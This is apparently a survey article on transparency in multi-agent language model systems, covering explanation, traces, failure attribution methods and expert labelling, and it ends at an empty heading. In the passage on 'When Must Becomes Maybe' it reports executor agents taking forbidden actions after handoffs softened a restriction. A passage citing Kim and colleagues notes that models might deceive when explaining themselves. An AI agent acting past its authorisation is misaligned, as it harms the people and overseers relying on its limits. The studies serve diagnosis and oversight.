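# Transparency in multi-agent language model systems: explanation, interpretability, uncertainty, stated limitations and reproducibility

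## What transparency means for a system of several language model agents

A multi-agent language model system is software in which several programs, each running a large language model, work on one task and build on one another's results. *Exploring Human-AI Collaboration Using Mental Models of Early Adopters* (Naik, Toombs and colleagues, 2025) describes such systems that Microsoft employees built to write release notes, analyse suspected phishing e-mails and automate nurses' check-ups. *AI Transparency in the Age of LLMs* (Liao and Vaughan, 2023) describes transparency as support for appropriate human understanding of a system, and adds that different people want that understanding for different purposes. For example, a developer wants to find a fault, while a patient who has asked about her medicines wants to know whether to act on the answer.

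Transparency is harder to achieve with several agents. A the chatbot's answer comes from one model reading one conversation. In a multi-agent system, the answer also depends on what each agent received from the others, in what order, and what information was lost along the way. An engineer may inspect every agent separately and find nothing wrong, even though the system's final answer is wrong. Much of the research is therefore about which facts about the whole system cannot be learned by inspecting each agent separately.

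### Agents, tool calls and orchestrators

A language model takes in a text, called its context, and produces a continuation. The context consists of instructions, the conversation so far, and any documents the surrounding software has added. Only the context and what the model learned in training can affect its output.

An agent is a language model run in a loop with instructions, a context and usually tools, so that it can take several steps towards a goal. The tools are ordinary programs, such as a search engine or a database. To call a tool, the model outputs a short structured request, for instance the name of the search tool and the words to look up. The software runs the tool, adds the result to the context and runs the model again. The loop stops when the model produces a final answer or the software reaches a limit on steps. *Interpreting Agentic Systems* (Zhu, Gandhi and colleagues,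 2026) illustrates the move to agents with programming assistants. Early ones returned a suggestion for code that a user had pasted in, while later ones search a whole project, edit its files and run the result.

A multi-agent system has two or more agents whose outputs enter one another's contexts. Many authors call such systems "agentic AI", a term some also use for a single agent. An orchestrator, which may be a plain program or another agent, decides which agent acts next and what that agent sees.

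Three arrangements are common. In a chain, each agent receives the output of the one before. In a hierarchy, a lead agent splits the task, assigns the parts to subordinate agents and combines their results. In an open discussion, which researchers often call a flat arrangement, the agents write to one another directly or into a shared conversation. Working systems tend to follow fixed sequences. In *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) used interviews to study 20 agent deployments, some with only one agent, and found that developers had set the sequence of tasks in advance in 16 of the 20.

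The arrangement of agents affects how a system fails, though studies disagree about which arrangement holds up best. *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents* (2024) made some agents faulty on purpose. The hierarchy lost the least performance, the flat arrangement about twice as much and the chain more than four times as much. *When Messages Go Wrong* (2026) instead introduced faults into communication between agents. The flat arrangement kept 53.0% task success, while the chain and the hierarchy both fell to about 3%. The two results are less opposed than they look, because a second route to the evidence seems to matter more than the name of the arrangement. In the earlier study, the lead agent saw several versions of the same sub-answer. In the later one, the flat arrangement had an extra branch that carried the evidence past the fault, and its large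 advantage appeared when that branch already held the information that later agents needed.

In the 2026 experiments, 51.6% of the flat arrangement's failures were silent, meaning that they passed without detection, compared with only about 18% of the other two arrangements' failures. But the flat arrangement failed on 32.1% of the runs in that comparison, and the other two failed on nearly 95%. Roughly one run in six therefore failed silently under each arrangement, and the failures that the extra branch eliminated were ones that somebody would have noticed.

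### An example with four agents

Suppose a patient asks whether she may take two medicines together, and four agents handle the question in a chain. A searcher calls a search tool and returns extracts from medical documents. An analyst reads the extracts and writes a note on the risk. A checker reads the note for mistakes and passes it on with a verdict. A writer turns the approved note into a paragraph for the patient. The orchestrator, a few lines of ordinary code, runs the four agents in this order.

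The trace of a run is its time-ordered record: prompts, messages, tool calls, results and outputs. Engineers can draw it as an execution graph, with a node for each output and an arrow to every later output that used it. Leaving aside the patient's question, which all four agents receive, this graph has four nodes and three arrows:

searcher's extracts → analyst's note → checker's verdict → writer's answer

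The graph has no arrow from the extracts to the checker, so the checker cannot compare the analyst's note with them. Suppose that, according to one extract, the combination is safe below a certain dose, but the analyst's note omits the dose. The note is coherent, so the checker approves it, and the patient reads that the medicines are safe together and that a second agent has checked the answer. The statement about the check is true but misleads her. Testing the checker on its own would not reveal the problem, because the checker may be excellent at finding mistakes in the notes it receives. The fault shows only in the graph, and adding an arrow from the extracts to the checker would give the checker a chance of catching the omission.

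The shape of the graph depends on how the agents are arranged. With a lead agent and three searchers, the arrows branch out from the lead to the searchers and then converge again. In an open discussion where every message stays in every agent's context, each message may have an arrow to every later one, so a discussion of 40 messages can have 780 arrows. Such a graph contains a lot of information, but it is hard to tell from it which message mattered.

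### Five things that people ask of such a system

| Notion | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Explainability | The capacity to give a particular audience a true and usable account of why the system did something | A pharmacist learns that the answer rests on one leaflet and that the note left out its dose limit |
| Interpretability | The degree to which people can understand the mechanism itself, including the models' internal computation | A researcher can follow how the analyst's model gets from the leaflet's wording to a judgement of risk |
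| Reported uncertainty | A statement, attached to a result, of how likely the result is to be wrong | The answer carries a confidence of 70% |
| Stated limitations | A standing description of what the system cannot do or does badly | A notice warns that the searcher opens only pages in English |
| Reproducibility | The ability to obtain the same result again | The same question gets the same verdict tomorrow |

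A run can be reproducible without being explainable, or the reverse. If the engineers store the search results, freeze the software and remove the randomness from the models' choice of words, the four agents may produce identical text every time, and still nobody can say why the note leaves out the dose. If the search tool instead returns one leaflet on Monday and another on Tuesday, the answers differ, but the engineers can see why in the trace.

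An engineer can sometimes explain a system's answer without looking inside the models. If she swaps the leaflet for one with a different dose limit, reruns the chain several times and sees the answer change with it, she has learned that the answer depends on that limit. Understanding a mechanism inside one model may not be enough to explain the answer. Researchers might work out how the analyst's model represents a dangerous combination and still not know why the answer lacks a warning, because the warning was lost two steps later when the writer shortened the text.

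Uncertainty applies to a single answer, while limitations apply to the whole system, and reporting one does not convey the other. A system can be calibrated, meaning that answers it marks as 70% likely turn out right 70% of the time, without any user learning that its search agent skips pages in other languages. A parent can learn from a notice that the system does not cover children, but an adult who reads the same notice still doesn't know how certain her own answer is. *Challenges in Human-Agent Communication* (2024) says that people who lack a statement of limitations try the system out informally and may form a wrong picture of what it can do. Length is also an obstacle, since the document that describes GPT-4's capabilities and limits is more than 60 pages long.

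The term "reproducible" needs to be defined each time it is used, because "the same result" may mean the same text, the same actions, the same outcome or the same statistical finding over many runs. For example, two runs may produce differently worded warnings against taking the same two medicines together. Agreement between runs does not make an answer correct, since a system can return the same mistake a hundred times with 95% confidence. Raza, Sapkota and colleagues (2025), in *TRiSM for Agentic AI*, a review of trust and security in these systems, argue that randomness in the models' output makes results non-repeatable and so hinders tracing and auditing. This is a problem for an auditor who has to rerun the system, but an auditor with a full trace of the original run can follow it even if the run would not repeat.

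Research has covered the five aspects of transparency unevenly. Raza, Radwan and colleagues surveyed the literature in *Transparency in Agentic AI* and found major gaps in how systems communicate uncertainty and in how people attribute results to particular agents.

The vocabulary is unsettled as well. In the interviews for *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* (2025), 7 of 15 people from industry and academia treated "explainability" and "interpretability" as interchangeable, and the others distinguished them. The survey *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) explains the difference but then uses both words loosely. In *Explain To Decide* (2023), interpretability concerns the question "why?" and explainability concerns how the internal procedures work, which is nearly the reverse of the usage in the table. The table is closer to the review *Explainable Artificial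 Intelligence (XAI)* (2019), where interpretability is a passive characteristic of a model and an explanation is an interface that must be accurate and comprehensible.

Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025), in *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, use the newer term "agentic interpretability" for a conversation in which a model helps a person understand it, adapting to what that person seems to know. In the terms of the table, such a conversation produces explanations. A separate test is needed to establish whether they are faithful, meaning that the stated reasons match what actually caused the behaviour. Kim and colleagues consider the method less suitable for high-stakes cases in which a model might deceive.

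### What thirteen builders wanted to see

In *So There's a Catch-22 Here*, Naik, Passi and colleagues (2026) asked people who build multi-agent systems what transparency means to them. They interviewed 13 employees of one large technology company, eight in technical jobs and five in others such as design and product management. All 13 had built a multi-agent tool, or at least a proof of concept, and used such tools in their own work. The researchers transcribed nine hours of recordings, labelled recurring ideas with 89 codes and grouped the codes into themes. Only one interview question was explicitly about transparency, but the subject also came up repeatedly in discussion of other topics.

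The answers differed so much that Naik and colleagues sorted them by audience. For developers, the interviewees wanted step-by-step records of messages and tool choices, along with open code and packages that would let others reproduce a result. One wanted to know what a given agent knows at all times, because corruption could enter there. (In the medicines example, this would reveal that a checker was working without the extracts.) For users, they wanted plain summaries, proof that the system works and clear boundaries. One remarked that products rarely come with a list of "all the things that it can't do". Another had tried showing a confidence estimate with each reply. For governance, which covers regulators and a company's own oversight, they wanted records of how agents used data, and model cards, which are short documents that describe a model's training data, suitable uses and known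 biases.

Most of these requests are for the trace, or for something a person could produce from it, and few concern the models' internal computation. Different audiences need different things from the trace. Naik and colleagues warn that the detail a developer needs may overwhelm a user, while a summary fit for users may omit what an auditor needs to see. *Less Interaction But More Explanation* (2026) proposes something in between for users, which is to label each step with the agent that performed it and the role it played, so that users who see a step marked as retrieval are prompted to check the sources.

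Naik and colleagues also distinguish proactive from reactive transparency. Transparency is proactive when builders include explanations, open code or model cards from the start, which takes effort before anyone knows whether the system is worth it. It is reactive when people investigate after a failure, which is when developers usually start to care, one interviewee thought. Reactive work may become mere damage control, and it also depends on earlier decisions, since nobody can consult a log that the system never kept. They therefore suggest a baseline of proactive measures with room for investigation afterwards.

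The "catch-22" of the title comes from an interviewee who called transparency paramount to trust but expected prospective customers to ask first for proof that the system works. On this account, organisations demand transparency once they already rely on the system. That is a catch-22 only if proving that the system works requires seeing what it did, which is at least partly true in the medicines example. Test results can show that the chain answered a set of questions correctly, but only the trace shows whether the checker had any part in that. Pan and colleagues surveyed practitioners across many industries and found a similar order of priorities. Among those with deployed agents, 38% put core technical performance first, against 17% for compliance and 3% for governance. The survey question was about priorities in development, though, so it does not test what makes a customer buy.

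It is doubtful how far the interview findings apply beyond one company. The 2026 paper does not name the company, but *Exploring Early Adopters’ Use of AI Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (Naik, Snellinger and colleagues, 2025), presented at a 2025 conference, reports interviews with developers and creators at Microsoft and gives the same figures of 13 participants, nine hours and 89 codes. The two papers therefore almost certainly share one set of interviews and should not count as independent evidence. According to the 2025 paper, an attempt to recruit from outside developer communities brought one reply, which the researchers excluded, and the participants knew only prototypes and internal tools. If the participants are the same people, they were describing systems older than the agents of 2026.

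The study's main weakness is that it recruited nobody as an outside customer, auditor or regulator, so its "user" and "governance" needs are what builders believe those people need. A larger sample of builders would not fix this. The study also collected opinions and tested no system, so it does not show whether a patient would notice that the dose had gone missing if the agents' exchange were displayed as a group chat, as one interviewee proposed.

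## What an explanation of the system has to account for

Researchers designed most AI explanation methods for models that turn one input into one prediction. Feature attribution gives each part of the input a score for its influence on the output. LIME, a common version, makes many small changes to the input, records how the output changes and fits a simple model to the results. SHAP uses the Shapley value from game theory. It adds the parts of the input one at a time, in every possible order, and scores each part by how much adding it changes the output on average. A counterfactual explanation gives the smallest change to the input that would have changed the output.

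In the medicines example, an engineer could apply these methods to the writer. Attribution might show that the reassuring paragraph depends on the words "no significant interaction" in the approved note. A counterfactual might show that if the note had included a dose limit, the answer would have included one too. Both explanations would be accurate, but they start from what the writer received. They leave out which agents the orchestrator asked, that the checker worked without the extracts, and that the extracts contained a dose limit missing from the note. They also don't explain why the run stopped. The searcher may have read everything relevant, or it may have reached its limit of three searches.

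The engineer could instead treat the four agents as the parts and ask how much each contributed. Zhu and colleagues explain why SHAP fails here: it needs a meaningful result for every subset of the parts, and a checker with no note to check produces none. Suppose the chain gives an answer only when all four agents are present. An engineer can add them in 24 orders, the answer always appears with the last one added, and each agent comes last in six orders. SHAP therefore gives each agent a quarter of the credit, whether or not the analyst lost the dose. (Replacing an agent with a better one is more informative than removing it, and methods of assigning blame build on that.)

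Raza and colleagues are more hopeful about attribution in *TRiSM for Agentic AI*. They suggest treating a signal from another agent as a "feature", so that the scores show which incoming message influenced a decision. This works for messages that arrived, but a dose limit that never reached the writer gets no score.

*AppSci-Bench* (2026) reports a case in which information was lost between two agents. An orchestrator delegated coding to a sub-agent that received only what the orchestrator wrote in each request. The finished program had to read a contract from a field called "file_data". The orchestrator had this name but left it out of the request, so the sub-agent wrote code that looked for three other names, and the program never received the contract. The benchmark distinguishes this "hand-off loss" from cases where the orchestrator never obtained the information and cases where the sub-agent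 had it and still made a mistake. The faulty code may look the same in all three cases, so an engineer can tell them apart only by comparing what the orchestrator had with what it passed on.

The software around the agents also loses information. *Context Is a Pipeline, Not a Window* (2026) follows a tool's result through that software, which may shorten the result before the model reads it, stop an agent at a turn limit, or drop older parts of the conversation. A finding may also fail to reach the agent that writes the verdict, or be lost between runs. Roth, Edwards and colleagues (2026), in *From Models to Systems*, therefore argue for system-level explanations, which cover the tools a system used, how it used them and how the results affected its behaviour.

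### The argument from readable parts

One might reply that a system whose agents write to each other in ordinary language needs no special explanation. The argument runs:

1. People can read every message.
2. The system does nothing beyond its messages and actions.
3. Therefore the system is transparent.

Anyone can read the analyst's note, unlike the numbers inside a neural network. Agents can influence one another during a run only through their contexts, so a complete record of those contexts would contain everything they learned from each other.

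Even when people can read each message, they may be unable to read them all or see how they relate. In *DiLLS*, Sheng, Lin and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight people who build multi-agent systems, and all eight found it hard work to reconstruct a run from its logs. The logs often contain hundreds of exchanges, and related steps may lie far apart. One interviewee had to infer whether the agents had carried out their plan, because the log did not record it. Another warned against judging a failed step in isolation, since a later step may have made up for it.

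A clear message may also mislead a reader who has not seen what it was based on. *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with invented office tasks, such as sending a summary to a vendor before a security review had approved it. A reviewer with the full record identified the missing approval, a generator wrote a handoff, and an executor that saw the handoff but not the full policy chose an action. The main experiment had 1,296 runs, all with a correct review. When the handoff included the original restriction, the executor never took the forbidden action. When the handoff deferred responsibility for the problem, 76.7% of handoffs no longer presented the restriction as binding, and the executor took the forbidden action in 60.8% of runs. In one illustration, the handoff called the approval a "formality" to complete afterwards. Because the handoff still mentions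 the approval, a reader has to compare it with the review to notice the change.

The 60.8% partly reflects the set-up. Sun and colleagues chose conditions likely to weaken the restriction, and their basic policy for the executor let it proceed despite caveats. The finding about final actions is more general. When they replayed a set of damaged handoffs and told the executor to check authorisation, forbidden actions fell from 85.2% to 1.6%, although 95.3% of the handoffs still failed to present the restriction as binding. Someone checking only the final actions would have missed this problem in the handoffs.

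When agents hand over rules they had to work out for themselves, as in *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (2026), a reader may have no earlier text to check the handoff against.

Groups of agents also behave in ways that tests of single agents do not reveal. In *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (2024), agents that seemed unbiased when tested alone developed a shared bias through repeated interaction. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2025) tested pairs of words, running 1,000 trials per pair in which a group of 24 agents settled on one of the two words. It compared the results with the choices of agents that had no memory of earlier rounds. Some groups agreed on the word their members had initially disfavoured. The effect varied widely between models and between pairs of words. Reading every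 message from one such run would not show whether its outcome was typical.

Such effects may still be predictable. *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents* (2026) notes that researchers can describe a social situation to a single agent, query it many times and measure how it responds, and that earlier work has predicted group behaviour from such measurements. This weakens the idea that groups are inherently mysterious, but it doesn't show that reading each agent's output is enough to explain the group. The prediction also needs each agent's responses to situations that didn't arise in the run, and the transcript doesn't contain those.

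The second premise is false if the software shortens contexts without recording it. It also leaves out the models' internal computation. The analyst's note gives no reason for omitting the dose, and any reason an agent does give may be unfaithful. Zhu and colleagues add that an early error may surface only several steps later. They also say that explanations of separate components come in different forms that can't simply be combined, such as highlighted parts of an image for one component and a log of actions for another.

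A patient reader can establish what happened if the trace includes every context and every cut, but explaining why it happened also requires comparisons between messages and between runs.

### Attribution and traces compared

In *From Features to Actions*, Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues (2026) compare attribution with diagnosis from traces. To test attribution, they trained classifiers to sort job advertisements into IT and non-IT, made small changes to the data and measured how stable the ranking of influential words was. Spearman's ρ, which is 1 for identical rankings and near 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.86 for a simple model based on word frequencies and 0.61 for a small neural network.

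The traces came from two benchmarks, each with a single agent. TAU-bench Airline has 50 customer-service tasks, such as rebooking a flight, and its agent ran on OpenAI's o4-mini. AssistantBench has 33 tasks that require searching the web, and its agent ran on GPT-4.1. Another model, GPT-5, read each trace without being told whether the run had succeeded and marked which of six requirements the agent had violated. One requirement was consistent state tracking, which means keeping a coherent picture of the situation from step to step.

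On the airline tasks, GPT-5 found inconsistent state tracking in 52.6% of failed runs and 19.4% of successful ones. Runs with this violation succeeded 37.5% of the time, compared with 73.5% for the rest, a drop of 36 percentage points that the paper's abstract gives as a relative fall of 49%. Incorrect tool calls were more common in successful runs (45.2%) than in failed ones (31.6%), so a violation in a failed run may not have caused the failure. On AssistantBench, a poor choice of tool appeared in 48.4% of failed runs and in none of the successful ones, but only two runs succeeded.

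Some of the paper's counts conflict with its percentages. It reports 28 successes and 22 failures on the airline tasks, but its percentages fit 31 and 19. It also gives two successes out of 33 as 17.39%, which should be about 6%. If 31 and 19 are right, the main result is based on 16 runs with inconsistent state tracking, ten that failed and six that succeeded.

The study is also a less direct comparison than it sounds, because Chaduvula and colleagues never applied SHAP to the agents. They reduced each airline run to six yes-or-no labels from GPT-5, trained a simple model to predict success from the labels, and applied SHAP to that model. The most influential labels were alignment with the user's intent (0.473), state tracking (0.422) and correct tool use (0.415). They conclude that such scores summarise many runs but cannot locate the fault in one. That is true, but reducing the runs to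 labels had already removed the order of events before SHAP was applied. The paper gives a good reason to look for faults in traces, but much weaker grounds for relying on GPT-5 to find them, because it reports no comparison of GPT-5's labels with faults that people had located. Chaduvula and colleagues also caution that the findings may not extend to coordination among several agents.

### Summaries in layers

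Sheng and colleagues built DiLLS, a tool that helps developers find faults in systems where an orchestrator directs the other agents. It presents each run in three layers. The activity layer shows the system's plans, how it revised them and which actions it completed. The action layer lists the steps taken towards an action, with a short summary of each result. The operation layer contains the original logs. In the medicines example, a developer could start from the plan, open the action "check the note" and read the checker's log.

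DiLLS fills its upper layers by prompting the agents to report on their plans and progress and having a language model summarise the operations, so the summaries may be wrong. During the study, one developer saw that the system had counted a step as progress although the step had achieved no more than an earlier attempt. Because she could open the logs from the summary, she found that the agents seemed to have ignored some of what they had already learned.

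Twelve developers each diagnosed one failed run with DiLLS and another with a chronological log, and had 20 minutes for each. They reported an average of 3.67 failures with DiLLS and 2.25 with the log. Their confidence in their findings averaged 4.50 out of 5 with DiLLS and 3.42 with the log. They also agreed with each other more when using DiLLS. Three people examined each case in each condition, and 58% of the failures found with DiLLS were reported by all three, compared with 20% of those found with the log.

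Sheng and colleagues had no independent list of the true failures, and the developers did not test their proposed repairs, so the study measured how many problems people reported and how sure they felt. The higher agreement is encouraging, but people who read the same summary may agree on the same mistake.

### A minimum record

In *Transparency in Agentic AI*, Raza and colleagues propose a standard record for each outcome, the Minimal Explanation Packet. It has six components:

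| Component | What it would hold in the medicines example |
|---|---|
| Plan summary, with decision points and rejected alternatives | Search, analyse, check, write; any second search that the system considered and rejected |
| Evidence references | Identifiers for the leaflets, and hashes (short codes that reveal whether a file has changed) |
| Tool traces | Search terms, results and errors |
| Policy and fairness deltas | Safety rules that the run triggered, and any disparities found between groups of people |
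| Cryptographic signatures with timestamps | Evidence of who issued the record and when |
| Estimated resource consumption | Energy, carbon emissions and computing steps |

Before releasing an answer, the software would check the packet. It would hold the answer for human review if a signature was missing, the hashes did not match, the agents had departed too far from the plan, or a fairness measure exceeded its limit. In a multi-agent system, each agent would issue a packet, and links between the packets would show which other agents' work each agent had used.

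The faulty medicines run could pass all of these checks even though the dose is missing from the note, because the agents followed the plan and the leaflet is unaltered. The six components do not explicitly include the context that each agent received, which would show an auditor that the checker lacked the extracts. Another part of the survey calls for "state snapshots", which might cover this context, but the survey's sample packet has no such field. Chaduvula and colleagues, some of whom also worked on the survey, use the same name for a looser set of three parts: the explanation, its supporting evidence and context, and signs of its reliability. The survey proposes the packet but does not test it on a deployed system or with users.

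### Testing whether an explanation helps

Zhu and colleagues propose judging explanations by whether they help people predict, prevent and diagnose failures. Asking readers whether an explanation convinced them is a worse test, because a wrong answer can come with a convincing explanation.

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested explanations on readers who could not easily check the answers. They showed high-school graduates eight hard science and mathematics problems with answers from DeepSeek R1, four correct and four wrong, and paid a bonus for judging the answers correctly. Five groups of 25 people each saw a different kind of explanation. The figures below for wrong answers are calculated from the paper's reported accuracy.

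| Shown with the question | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Share of accepted answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 61% | 53% | 47% |
| Answer and summary of the model's reasoning | 65% | 52% | 44% |
| Answer and full reasoning | 76% | 55% | 42% |
| Answer and argument for it | 75% | 58% | 44% |
| Answer and arguments for and against it | 68% | 47% | 41% |

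A one-sided argument made people more willing to accept both correct and wrong answers, raising overall acceptance from 57.3% to 66.0%. Arguments for and against led people to accept more of the correct answers and fewer of the wrong ones. Palod and colleagues conclude that one-sided explanations and reasoning traces persuade without informing, but their figures show a less stark difference. The share of accepted answers that were wrong was highest with no explanation, and people who saw the full reasoning were right overall as often as those who saw both sides (60.4%). Each group made only about 100 judgements of wrong answers, so a gap of five percentage points amounts to about five judgements.

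By contrast, in a smaller study, *LLM4Trust* (2026), 20 volunteers answered 12 questions with and without a model's explanations, and the explanations raised their accuracy by 28.97% and their confidence by 24.73%. Those averages do not show the explanations' effect when the model was wrong, which is when an explanation can do harm.

Researchers could test an explanation of the medicines system by giving pharmacists finished runs, half of them with a planted fault such as the lost dose. The pharmacists would judge each answer, name the step that went wrong and predict what a different leaflet would have changed. Scoring the sound and faulty runs separately would show whether the explanation had improved their judgement or had only made them more likely to agree with the system.

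## Assigning blame and credit to individual agents

To decide which agent to change after a failed run, an engineer needs to identify the mistake that caused the failure. This requires a rule, because failed runs often contain several mistakes, some of them harmless. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) proposed one, called the decisive error, which later studies have largely adopted. It works well when one agent makes one mistake. When several agents share responsibility, an engineer can reach different conclusions about which agent to blame for the same run, depending on the version of the rule she uses.

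### The decisive error

Suppose that agent $i$ made a mistake at step $t$ of a failed run. The pair $(i,t)$ is a decisive error if the run would succeed after keeping the earlier steps, replacing the action at step $t$ with a correct one, and letting the run continue from there. If a run has several decisive errors, Zhang and colleagues count the earliest.

In the failed medicines run, the analyst left the dose limit out of its note. With a corrected note, the checker would still approve and the writer would mention the limit, so the analyst's step is a decisive error. The searcher made no mistake, and the checker and the writer acted correctly on what they received. An engineer could also fix the run by inserting a verdict that points out the missing limit, but the checker could not have known about the limit. A "correct action" must therefore be one the agent could have taken with the context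 it received.

The system's design did not pass the extracts to the checker, which also contributed to the failure. This omission cannot be a decisive error, because it belongs to no particular agent or step.

The definition also depends on what happens after the correction. Zhang and colleagues write that the later actions are "adjusted accordingly to ensure correctness". Taken literally, this would make almost every mistake decisive, even a misspelt search that did no harm, because every later mistake would be corrected too. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) instead lets the later steps follow from the correction, so the same agents continue with the same tendencies as before.

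### Shared errors and omissions

Suppose the analyst omits the dose limit from its note and the writer, to keep answers short, deletes every caution it receives. Either fault would be enough to produce the wrong answer, so the run has two serious mistakes but no decisive error. The writer would delete the limit even if the note included it, and a corrected writer would still have no limit to pass on.

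Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *DCFA*, widen the definition to cover failures that no single correction can undo, by making the decisive error the one whose correction reduces the failure most. If the outcome is only pass or fail, the errors tie, because neither correction alone changes the result. Their scoring method corrects the steps one after another and credits each step with the improvement its correction adds. Here the analyst's correction would add nothing and the writer's would add everything, so the writer would be blamed, whereas under Zhang and colleagues' literal wording it would be the analyst. The engineer has to repair both, so if she is given only one name, her system will still fail.

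Suppose the checker now has the extracts and can return a rejected note to the analyst for revision. The analyst omits the limit again, and the checker overlooks the omission. Correcting either agent's error would have prevented the failure, so both errors are decisive, and the analyst is blamed because it acted first. The same applies whenever a checker misses an earlier decisive error, so an engineer who counts only the earliest decisive errors could run a useless checker for months without seeing it blamed.

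One training method for single models treats every step after the first error as invalid. Yang, Mallick and colleagues (2025) argue in *Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?* that in a multi-agent system this would penalise an agent for trying to repair another agent's mistake.

Omissions are harder to attribute. The missing dose limit can at least be traced to a particular note. But suppose the answer is wrong because no agent asked whether the patient takes a third medicine. Any of them could have asked, and the trace contains no step at which one of them made a mistake. To name a step, the engineer has to decide which agent should have asked, and by when. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a disagreement of this kind, in which one analyst expects the agents to search the web first and another accepts a start with code. They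 blame different steps because they have different plans in mind.

### Finding the error from the log

Zhang and colleagues built the Who&When dataset to test whether language models can find decisive errors. It contains 184 failed runs on questions from two benchmarks, GAIA and AssistantBench. For 126 of the runs, an algorithm assembled each team of agents, and the logs have at most ten steps. The other 58 runs come from Magentic-One, a hand-built general-purpose system with five agents, and their logs have up to 130 steps.

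Three experts named the responsible agent and the decisive step in each run. This took them about 84 hours, or about 27 minutes per run. Each expert was unsure of 15% to 30% of the cases, and the three discussed those until they agreed.

The study tried three ways of using a model to find the error:

- The model reads the whole log at once and names an agent and a step.
- The model reads the log step by step and stops at the first step that it considers a decisive mistake.
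- The model decides which half of the log contains the error, then repeats this with the chosen half until one step remains.

With GPT-4o as the judge, reading the whole log was the most accurate way to identify the responsible agent (53.5% on average), while reading step by step was the most accurate way to identify the step (14.2%). Random guessing would average about 21% for the agent and 12% for the step, so the judge did much better than chance on the agent but only slightly better on the step. Accuracy on the exact step fell to nearly zero on the longest logs. Allowing an error of up to five steps either way raised the whole-log method's accuracy to 43.1% on the Magentic-One runs, which may be close enough for an engineer who will read that part of the log anyway.

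The methods were better at identifying which agent made decisive errors most often overall. All three correctly picked Magentic-One's web-browsing agent. This is a weak test, though, because a method that always blamed the browsing agent would also pass.

Several methods from 2026 turn the log into a graph before looking for the error. Liao and colleagues' method, EMFA, starts from the step where the failure becomes visible and follows the graph's arrows back to the outputs that contributed to it. A model then goes through those steps in order and marks where a deviation enters, is passed on by later agents or is corrected. In the medicines run, EMFA would work back from the writer's answer to the extracts, where the limit is present, and then mark the analyst's note as the step where the limit disappears. EMFA also looks for loops in which agents repeat the same attempt without progress.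 The two searches produce up to four possible causes, and the model judges for each whether a minimal repair would have prevented the failure.

The table gives accuracy when the judge does not know the correct answer to the original question. All four methods use GPT-4o.

| Method | Agent, assembled teams | Agent, Magentic-One | Step, assembled teams | Step, Magentic-One |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 29.1% | 12.0% | 19.1% | 4.2% |
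| Whole log at once | 51.1% | 53.4% | 13.5% | 3.5% |
| Step by step | 26.0% | 32.8% | 15.3% | 8.8% |
| Halving the log | 30.1% | 36.2% | 16.6% | 6.9% |
| EMFA | 66.7% | 74.1% | 50.0% | 32.8% |

On the short logs, all three of the 2025 methods did worse than chance at finding the step. EMFA found it about half the time in those logs and about a third of the time in the long ones. The previous best method, CHIEF, found the step in 29.3% of the 58 Magentic-One runs, only two runs fewer than EMFA. EMFA did worse with each of the three other models that Liao and colleagues tried, falling to 24.6% on the Magentic-One steps with DeepSeek-V4-Flash. None of the four models was among the strongest available in 2026, so these figures may understate what EMFA can do.

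Wang and colleagues' method, DCFA, also builds a graph. It draws an arrow between two steps only if a model judges the earlier one both necessary and sufficient for the later one. It then searches outwards from the most suspect step and predicts how correcting the neighbouring steps would change the outcome. DCFA is given the correct answer to the question, so its results are not directly comparable with EMFA's. Averaged over six models, it found the exact step in 44.8% of the assembled-team runs and 20.7% of the Magentic-One runs, compared with 27.7% and 13.5% for reading step by step under the same conditions. Wang and colleagues did not report how often it identified the right agent.

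In one case analyzed with DCFA, the agents had to find a missing character in a program and answered "k" instead of a backtick. A browsing agent had returned incomplete definitions of the programming language, the orchestrator had passed them on unchecked, and an assistant had then made up a solution. DCFA attributed the failure to the assistant because it predicted that correcting either earlier step would help but not fully repair the answer.

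### What the expert labels measure

EMFA and DCFA both use counterfactual questions to test suspected causes of a failure, but a model answers them by reading the log, without rerunning the agents. Liao and colleagues defend this on the grounds that the experts who annotated Who&When also relied on judgement. The scores therefore measure agreement with those experts, who may have been wrong about what would have prevented the failure.

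Experts often disagree when they work separately. In and colleagues had three experts independently mark every faulty step in 289 failed runs from the same two kinds of system. Of the steps that anyone marked, all three marked 16.2%, two marked 27.8%, and only one marked 56.1%. Some of this disagreement probably arose because the instructions deliberately omitted guidance on what a correct strategy would look like. Zhang and colleagues' experts had a stricter definition and had to settle on one step, which produces cleaner labels but hides any remaining disagreement.

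In and colleagues propose ranking the steps by how many experts blame them, and scoring models on how well they reproduce the ranking. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.44 on the hand-built system's runs and 0.79 on the automatically assembled ones, compared with 0.13 and 0.31 for a random ranking. They conclude that earlier studies made models look worse than they are by accepting only one answer. That probably explains part of the difference, but the new task is also more lenient, since a model earns credit for listing several plausible steps. Engineers can still use such a list to start with the steps that everybody blames.

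A failure taxonomy sorts failed runs by type, such as those that lost a requirement or those that stopped too early, without naming the step at fault. MAST, a benchmark with 1,600 runs, labels failures this way, and In and colleagues point out that its labels apply to a run as a whole. Engineers can count the types over many runs to help decide what to work on first, but the counts don't show that a type of mistake caused the failures in which it appears. In Chaduvula and colleagues' airline tasks, for example, incorrect tool calls were more common in the successful runs.

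Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) object to taxonomies for this reason in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*. They argue that a claim about how an agent's history affected its behaviour needs an experiment, or at least an estimate that experiments have validated. The experimenter should freeze the run partway through, change only the history that the agent sees, and let the run continue. She should also measure how faithfully the restored run matches the original. According to Pakhomov and Nijkamp, no existing rerun method reports this.

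### Replacing "would have succeeded" with a probability

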